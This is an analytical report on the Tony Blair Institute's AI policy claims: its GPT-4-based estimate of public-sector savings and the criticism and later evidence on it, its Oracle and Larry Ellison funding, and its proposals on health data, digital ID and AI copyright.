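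TBI left ministers to decide what to do with the savings. They could reinvest the money, and 1 per cent of GDP would pay for about a third more NHS staff. Or they could cut the workforce by about a sixth and keep the money, which TBI expected to leave public debt 27 percentage points of GDP lower by 2050 than otherwise. Only the second choice directly relieves the public finances, because the government would have to pay any extra staff. Those staff might still be worth more to the country than lower debt.

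### The objections, and TBI's reply

The technology news site 404 Media published *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* the next day. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, told the site that TBI might as well have consulted a Magic 8 ball, a toy that answers questions at random. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) also quoted her as saying that "no amount of remixing" would turn a language model's text into a sound empirical basis.

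TBI told PC Gamer that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results" but built on academic papers and empirical research, tested its rules on the sample of 200 tasks and checked the final output against real applications. It added that Blair knew how his staff had produced the figures and that he had said at the conference that such predictions had "no definitive precision".

The reply refutes the comparison with a Magic 8 ball. Under TBI's rules, GPT-4 estimated that telemarketers could save nearly 60 per cent of their time and motorcycle mechanics almost none, a difference that a random toy would not have produced. But a sensible ranking of jobs does not show that the estimated saving in pounds is right. If GPT-4 ranked every job correctly but overstated every saving by half, the ranking would look just as good, and the gross saving would fall from £41 billion to about £27 billion.

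TBI's checks do little to rule this out. Its spokesperson said it had "trained" a version of ChatGPT, by which TBI meant giving it written rules. The 200 tasks were about 1 per cent of the total, and staff had used the same tasks to revise the rules, so good agreement on them is weak evidence about the other 19,000. TBI also compared its estimates for management analysts (24.7 per cent) and project managers (19.5 per cent) with an experiment on similar work, and found them "very close". That is real evidence, but it concerns office work that suits language models and is of little use for judging work in a prison or a school.

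Olson also pointed out that American job descriptions fit the NHS poorly, and that GPT-4 worked through several steps on vague descriptions and could make an error at each. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a shared bias would not. The "wisdom of the crowd" defence has the same weakness, because it relies on people making independent mistakes, and much of what people have written about AI repeats the same few claims.

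Dallas Card, in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, gave the most useful criticism, which TBI did not refute in its reply. He credited TBI with describing its method openly, but found too little detail for anyone to repeat the work, and wanted extensive validation and the intermediate data. He also thought the people mocking the work had missed a deeper problem, which was that human experts might not have done much better. One O*NET task, for example, is to compile and analyse data on matters such as drainage for environmental reports. Software already does part of this, and better software would change the job itself, so it is unclear what an expert would be estimating.

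Practitioners worried more about installation. Bill Conner, who runs the software company Jitterbit, told ITPro's *Tony Blair thinks AI is a silver bullet for public sector efficiency* (2024) that the savings were feasible and that his own company had seen savings of up to 40 per cent in some business processes. But he warned that AI could create more work than it saved where old data sits in systems that do not connect. Conner sells software that connects such systems, so both remarks call for some caution. TBI did include data upgrades in its costs, and it found the net benefit "only somewhat sensitive" to the cost and speed of the rollout, which is unsurprising when the long-run costs are a tenth of the gross benefit. The net benefit depends almost entirely on the hours saved and on what the government does with them.

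### What later studies measured

TBI's estimate of the share of work that AI could help with has held up well. *Mapping the Potential* (Hashem, Bright and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, used online diaries instead of American job descriptions. Public-sector workers kept the diaries over two 24-hour periods for a pilot survey by the Office for National Statistics (Nguyen, 2025, *Working time in the public sector*). The study scored each activity from 0 to 1 for its exposure to generative AI. It found that AI could support activities taking up 41 per cent of public-sector time, according to BABL AI's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. The share was 49 per cent in education and 33 per cent in health care. The overall figure is close to TBI's 40 per cent of tasks, although TBI also counted robots and sensors. Neither figure measures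 how much faster the work would go.

The largest British trial gives a lower figure. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the government provided 20,000 staff in 12 organisations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of a standard civil-service day. This does not refute TBI's estimate, because Copilot is only one product and TBI was estimating the effect of every kind of AI in full use.

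Even the 26-minute figure is shaky, because it comes from users' own estimates rather than timed work. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users estimated their savings by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts averaged the midpoints. There was no comparison group. Only 2 per cent of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, so keen users were probably more likely to respond. The Government Digital Service advised reading the figure alongside other research on the value of self-reported savings, but ministers told Parliament that the experiment had "used a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025).

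The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the trial, examined its own 1,000 licences more closely. Its *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* reported that about 70 per cent of users were volunteers and the rest were randomly chosen. About 300 agreed to let the department analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Evaluators found small time savings on most tasks, especially writing, but scheduling and making images took longer than before. They "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity", as quoted in Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). The evaluation would have struggled to detect a modest gain because it had so few participants and no comparison group, but headlines made its finding sound like a negative result.

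The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* reports a randomised trial, which can separate the effect of AI from the enthusiasm of volunteers. Researchers recruited 500 people online and compared those given a language model released in early 2025 with a control group that worked without one. The four tasks represented common work activities: monitoring, drafting specifications, planning, and interpreting information for others. Across all four, people with AI scored 25 per cent higher and earned 61 per cent more points per minute, but the difference in time taken was not statistically significant. Planning showed no significant gain on any measure, while interpreting information took 42 per cent less time with AI.

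If average scores rose by 25 per cent and points per minute by 61 per cent, the time taken should have fallen by roughly a fifth (1.25 ÷ 1.61 is 0.78). The pilot was too small to distinguish a fall of that size from chance, so its results are compatible with TBI's estimate and with a much smaller saving. They also suggest that much of the benefit may be better work, which TBI's method left out and which does not reduce a wage bill.

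In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed this kind of evidence and found it much more mixed than the headline numbers suggested. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) lists the recurring faults. Most studies measured time or cost but not whether services improved, many left out the lifetime cost of the technology, and few followed users for long. The institute also objected to industry involvement and selective use of good results, and wanted researchers to publish ranges instead of "false precision". TBI handled costs better than many studies did, but the single figure of 20 per cent, repeated on the radio, is a fair example of that false precision.

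### Whether saved time becomes saved money

Even if AI saves a fifth of an official's time, the official still draws a full salary. A manager can cut one post in five only if the work can move between people and no other work is waiting. Connected by Data argued that much of the public sector always has more work waiting. A service with a backlog will clear it faster, and a policy team that can do more research will get requests for more.

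This leaves clerical jobs where demand is steady, such as answering calls and entering data from paper forms, and the government has already made many of the savings there. Between 2010 and 2024, DWP cut its most junior administrative grades by 63 per cent and the tax authority cut its own by 59 per cent. Connected by Data saw better prospects where queues cost money, such as when elderly patients occupy hospital beds while waiting for social care. Faster assessments could free those beds without job cuts.

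The government has since adopted its own large estimate, that digitising public services would yield £45 billion a year, mostly from workforce productivity. Officials told a parliamentary committee that they had assumed technology could automate all routine tasks and 10 per cent of other tasks, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, replied that he did not know what a routine task was and doubted that the government did either. A much smaller official estimate put the gains in the civil service at £4.8 billion, in answer to a parliamentary question.

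In November 2024, TBI estimated that AI could save 23.8 per cent of working time in the private sector. In the scenario it thought most likely, firms turned only a quarter of the saved time into job cuts and kept the other workers to produce more. If public bodies did the same, the £41 billion in TBI's July report would shrink to about £10 billion, or about £6 billion after running costs. A determined government could cut more deeply than a growing firm would want to, though long hospital waiting lists would make the cuts hard to defend.

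### Jobs, and a faster technology

The assumption that firms keep most of their workers also explains why the Tony Blair Institute was calm about unemployment. It expected AI to displace 1 million to 3 million jobs gradually, with losses peaking at 60,000 to 275,000 a year. Britain had averaged 450,000 redundancies a year over the previous decade. TBI also expected growth to create new work for most of the people affected, so its best guess was that AI would add only the low hundreds of thousands to unemployment before the effect faded.

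This forecast depends on timing as much as on economics. In the main scenario, job losses peak around 2040, which gives people years to find other work. TBI left human-level AI out of the analysis because it thought such systems were probably decades away, and cited forecasters who gave them a 12 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. It still recommended contingency plans for more radical change.

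The July paper was likewise a "snapshot" of what AI could do in 2024. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and can carry out long tasks that it could only assist with. TBI had modelled some progress, and calculated that saving a further 1 per cent of workers' time each year would raise the net saving to 1.9 per cent of GDP by 2050. Better models make saving a fifth of working time more plausible, but they would also give workers less time to adjust, which casts doubt on the mild unemployment forecast.

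The main dispute has therefore shifted from what AI can do to whether departments can deploy it and whether anyone measures the results, in finished cases and errors as well as minutes. So far, public-sector employment has risen to 6.2 million and staff costs to £260 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key*. These increases do not refute a forecast for the 2030s, but TBI expects the first £10 billion a year in savings by the end of this parliament.

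## Funding, public data and copyright: whose interests the programme serves

To save as much as Blair promised, departments would have to link their records and buy a great deal of technology. Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing, would be an obvious bidder. The personal foundation of its founder, Larry Ellison, is one of the Tony Blair Institute's main donors, so critics ask whether Blair's advice to governments also serves his donor.

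Two investigative newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, made the fullest case for this charge in the New Statesman in September 2025. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reported that Ellison's foundation had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. A longer version, Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, breaks this down into $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and $218 million pledged since then. TBI grew to more than 900 staff in at least 45 countries. Its turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million, while the British think tanks Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research had incomes of £4.3 million.

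Daniel Howden, director of Lighthouse Reports, later said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Ellison bankrolled TBI "almost entirely". The published figures do not support that. Gifts of $130 million over three years average about $43 million a year, or 30 per cent of the 2023 turnover. TBI would still be much smaller without the money.

### What documents show and what staff alleged

The reporters interviewed 29 current and former employees, most of whom asked for anonymity, and obtained government papers under freedom-of-information law. They wrote that there was no suggestion of illegality.

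The claims about access to British ministers are based on documents. In a private meeting, Blair told Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, that there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth" than AI. He also encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research organisation in Oxford that Ellison funds. This is the most awkward finding for Blair personally, because he was recommending a donor's organisation to a minister.

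TBI's financial documents show that in 2020 it offered "tech-related support" to one in five of the countries it worked in, and by 2022 to more than four in five. Ellison's money arrived between those years, but the Covid vaccination campaigns also began then, which gave many governments a reason to want digital health records.

The allegation of "tech sales" rests mostly on anonymous testimony. One former employee described being pulled into work that felt "a lot like tech sales and tech PR". Others said Oracle staff booked meetings with them to "scope out opportunities", and that Kenyan officials had heard so many Oracle pitches that they spoke sarcastically of "Uncle Larry". Two said sections about risks began to disappear from their draft reports. Former staff also described joint retreats with Oracle at TBI's London headquarters and, earlier, at Ellison's properties in the United States.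 One critic who gave his name, Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst on TBI's Africa team in 2022 and 2023, said senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about power supplies and cyber-attacks.

People who answer a journalist's message are more likely to be unhappy with their employer, and 29 is a small number for an organisation of this size. But the reporters said on the podcast that sources were worried about their non-disclosure agreements and took months to persuade, so other critics may have stayed silent. The accounts also come from people who worked in different countries, which makes them harder to dismiss as one office's grievance.

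Some of the examples are weaker evidence than they look. TBI's draft AI policy for Ethiopia, which proposed self-driving cars for a country on the brink of civil war, dates from 2020, before the foundation's donations. The timing suggests that TBI's enthusiasm for technology came before most of the money, although Oracle was already backing a TBI programme on health records around then. In a 2021 public tender, Rwanda complained of the "very high cost" of Oracle's licences. The complaint is evidence about Oracle's prices, but little evidence of what TBI advised in later years.

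TBI replied that it and Oracle were "two separate entities" and that it was proud of their joint work in some of the world's poorest countries. It said it did not "advocate for Oracle's commercial interests" or for any other technology provider, and that it worked with such companies because it believed technology "holds the key to the future". It described itself as impartial, said governments alone chose their suppliers, and denied any part in procurement. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, had told the media there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced".

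Blair takes no salary from TBI. In Geoghegan and Bulman's paraphrase, he answers that hostility to big technology companies, and to the people who made fortunes from them, stops progressive parties from facing the trade-offs of AI. He also believes technology can improve government and save lives in the poorest countries.

These replies deal with only part of the charge. An adviser can stay out of procurement and still persuade a government to want the kind of system that a few large companies sell. Ring-fencing stops a donation from paying for other work, but a donation reserved for technology projects will still lead TBI to do more of them.

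### Health records and the National Data Library

On 12 February 2025 Blair interviewed Ellison, who appeared by video link, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Blair asked what governments should do about AI, and Ellison said that a country should first "unify all of their data" so that an AI model could use it. He gave the NHS as an example of valuable but "fragmented" data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*, reported that Ellison wanted to include health records and citizens' genomes, and added that a central store could embolden hackers. Ellison promised earlier diagnosis, cheaper care and less fraud, and said that each country would need data centres on its own soil. According to Agência Pública, neither man mentioned the donations.

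Two weeks later TBI published its plan for the National Data Library, a Labour manifesto promise to bring together data from public bodies for research and better services. TBI estimated that linking the data could return up to £13 billion a year, according to Biometric Update's *Identity data sharing underpins Tony Blair plan to save $16B*. In May, Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the library and sent them its "initial scoping work".

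TBI's plan called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose", which Geoghegan and Bulman thought resembled Ellison's remarks. The resemblance is weak evidence of Ellison's influence, because a report of that kind takes longer to write than the two weeks between his remarks and its publication, and Blair had held the view for years. Blair's government began a national programme for electronic patient records in 2002, and he and Hague called for a single health-data infrastructure in February 2023.

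A paper from August 2024 is more damaging. In it, TBI found "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing system run by Oracle, and called using a platform from Palantir, a rival, "a controversial option". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that TBI does not advocate for any provider. TBI later recommended linking data from the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, all Oracle clients. This second recommendation proves little, because Oracle has won hundreds of British government contracts and has earned £1.1 billion from the public sector since the start of 2022, so almost any plan to join up data would involve its customers.

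TBI had more success with health data. In May 2024 it proposed a "single front door" to NHS data and an organisation outside the NHS to host the data under government control. After the election, the health department asked Charlotte Refsum, TBI's health policy director, to help design a public consultation on GP data and digital health ID. She then joined a government working group on data and technology for the NHS ten-year plan. The plan adopted both of TBI's proposals. Wellcome, a medical research charity, will host the new service, mostly with public money, so Oracle did not get custody of the records.

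Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University, objected that TBI did not want the NHS to build the capacity itself and was in effect saying "let's outsource to our buddies". NHS records go back to 1948 and, by one estimate, have a commercial value of up to £10 billion a year. How much of that reaches patients and taxpayers depends on who may use the data, where it stays and what companies pay, so an adviser who neglects these terms helps suppliers even without naming any. Howden said that there were well-developed proposals for controlled research inside Britain, which could raise money for the health service, and that Blair and Ellison left out what the country would receive in return.

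### Digital ID

Both TBI's support for digital ID and privacy campaigners' fear of it stem from how much easier it would make matching records held by different departments. As prime minister, Blair planned a national identity card, which privacy activists strongly opposed, according to UKAuthority. Parliament passed the law in 2006 and the next government scrapped the scheme in 2010. Blair and Hague revived the idea in February 2023. In July 2024 Blair advised Starmer to move "as the world is moving to digital ID", with immigration control as a key benefit, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID and AI are drivers of UK's economic future*.

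The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) thought Britain could introduce a digital ID system within three years. It expected net savings of almost £4 billion in this parliament and nearly £10 billion in the next, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK public sector must leverage AI for digital ID* (2024). TBI's paper *The Economic Case for a UK Digital ID* estimates the gain at around £2 billion a year, including £1.25 billion from less benefit fraud and £0.6 billion from extra tax.

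These estimates are consistent only if the system is cheap or some of the savings come early. Two full years of savings at £2 billion a year total £4 billion, which leaves almost nothing for building the system. Howden put the potential cost at £10 billion to £20 billion but did not explain the figure. If he is right, the scheme would need five to ten years of full savings to pay for itself.

The savings also depend on more than proof of identity, because many people who commit benefit fraud give their real names but hide what they earn or have saved. A digital ID would catch them only if officials used it to compare their claims with other records, and TBI's estimate does include "eligibility-verification checks". Campaigners fear this kind of linking because, with one identifier for everything, officials could assemble a detailed picture of a person's life, later governments could find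 new uses for it, and a single breach could expose a great deal.

*Time for Digital ID*, published by the Tony Blair Institute in September 2025, dismissed the "papers, please" image of an ID card as a caricature. It said that people would be able to prove particular facts about themselves and would gain control and convenience. A system that kept the information on a person's phone and revealed one fact at a time would protect privacy better, but officials would find less fraud because they would have less information to compare.

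Starmer's government announced a national digital ID scheme that week. Every citizen and legal resident would be able to get a free ID on a smartphone by the end of the parliament, and ministers said it would speed up services, reduce fraud and deter illegal migration. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital ID* (2025) called it "a landmark moment". Ministers had planned to make the ID compulsory for proving the right to work but dropped this requirement in January 2026. Howden said soon afterwards that the scheme had "retreated into the background".

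Before the announcement, a poll for the Tony Blair Institute had found 62 per cent in favour of digital ID and 19 per cent opposed. The institute's *What Does the UK Public Think About Digital ID?* accepted that the tone of the later debate could suggest "very limited public backing", but cited new research to argue that people still wanted a version with better services, value for money and "enforceable limits".

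### Copyright

In June 2023 Blair told Smith that "you've got to have a proper set of copyright protections" for artists whose work AI companies use. Asked whether this meant licences, he said only that policymakers should discuss it in depth with people who understood the subject.

TBI gave a more definite answer in April 2025, in a report by five authors. Blair was not one of them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright* backed the government's plan to let developers train AI on publicly available work unless the rights holder opted out. It made four recommendations:

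- International technical standards for opting out. Developers would check for opt-outs every time they trained a model, and would look for the owner's wishes even when they found a copy on another website.
- More openness from developers, tools that trace whose work a model has used, and private inspections by regulators.
- Clear rules on what counts as human creativity, and a one-off exception so that major rights holders could license 75 years of archive material without asking everyone with a stake in it.
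- A Centre for AI and Creative Industries and a payment scheme for creators, with money from a levy on broadband and mobile connections.

The paper compared training AI models to reading the news, where people profit from what they learn and owe the newspaper nothing beyond the price of access. It argued that strict British rules would drive developers away without stopping them from training models abroad and offering them in Britain. It acknowledged that opt-outs were difficult to run, because a web address shows where a recording is but not who owns the song, the performance and the recording. It also warned that courts might strike down a copyright exception that paid creators nothing.

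Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former executive at the AI company Stability AI, rejected the report's starting point. He argued that the law already requires a licence, so an opt-out would reduce creators' control because some would inevitably miss it. According to The Digital Insider's *Tony Blair Institute AI copyright report sparks backlash*, he also objected that machines learn on a vastly different scale from people. The novelist Jonathan Coe complained that all five authors came from science and technology. That is broadly right, though one leads research at an arts university's computing institute and a music producer wrote the foreword.

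Rob Corbidge of Glide Publishing Platform, which sells software to publishers, wrote that one could replace "opt-out" with "opt-in" in many passages and change little else. The same standards, registries and checks would work if developers had to wait for permission. The default determines who loses when a creator does nothing, and TBI chose the default that favours developers.

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) considered taxing AI companies to pay for the fund, but feared that this would deter investors and anger Washington. It proposed a 0.44 per cent charge on broadband and mobile bills instead. This would raise £200 million a year and cost 31p a month for someone paying £50 for broadband and £20 for a phone. TBI's press release, *Outdated copyright laws won’t support creative sector in age of AI*, described the fund as coming "via the tech sector", but the report promised "no direct impacts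 on technology companies". Music Business Worldwide's *Tony Blair’s institute just published an AI report* questioned whether the payments would be proportionate, given that recorded music alone earned $29.6 billion worldwide in 2024.

An opt-out is a form of copyright protection, so TBI did not strictly contradict what Blair had said in 2023. But if Newton-Rex is right about the law, an opt-out gives creators less protection than they already have.

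The government eventually abandoned the plan, so TBI's access to ministers was evidently not enough to win the argument against an organised industry. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, many of them based on template letters, and most respondents rejected the opt-out. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers wrote that they no longer preferred the opt-out and were uncertain whether reform would attract significant investment. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, called the opt-out "unworkable" when the government confirmed its position in May (*Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026).

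### From funding to advice

Blair tried to make digital ID law some fifteen years before the Ellison foundation's gifts, so the gifts were not the source of his belief in it. Ellison had backed the idea even earlier, calling for an American national ID card after the attacks of September 2001 and offering to supply the software free. TBI has also made proposals with no obvious benefit to Oracle. In June 2023, when the foundation was already a major donor, TBI staff proposed that the British state build its own AI models.

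Donations can increase the influence of someone who already agrees with the donor. They let that person employ hundreds of staff, publish constantly and offer a new minister ready-made policies that smaller think tanks cannot match. They may also affect which questions the staff pursue. TBI put less effort into examining whether the NHS could build its own systems, or whether developers should ask before using creative work, than into the options that suited technology companies. Conviction would explain this pattern as well as funding does, and only internal records, such as rejected drafts and donation conditions, could distinguish between the two explanations.

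TBI also lent staff to the government. Tom Westgarth, who had co-written the June 2023 report on AI, joined the small team working on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan while TBI paid his salary. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that TBI hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then immediately seconded them back to their old job. The Ellison Institute of Technology placed senior staff in the same department. These secondments bring expertise that the civil service lacks, but they also put staff from both the donor's institute and the think tank he funds inside the department that writes AI policy.

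In 2026 Zack Polanski, the leader of the Green Party, called for disclosure of TBI's contacts with the government. Officials had told Geoghegan and Bulman in 2025 that they dealt with a "wide range of stakeholders" and published quarterly details of meetings held by ministers and certain senior officials. That system has large gaps. The reporters needed freedom-of-information requests to learn what Blair had recommended to Kyle, and a list of outside meetings does not cover a secondee who works in the department every day.
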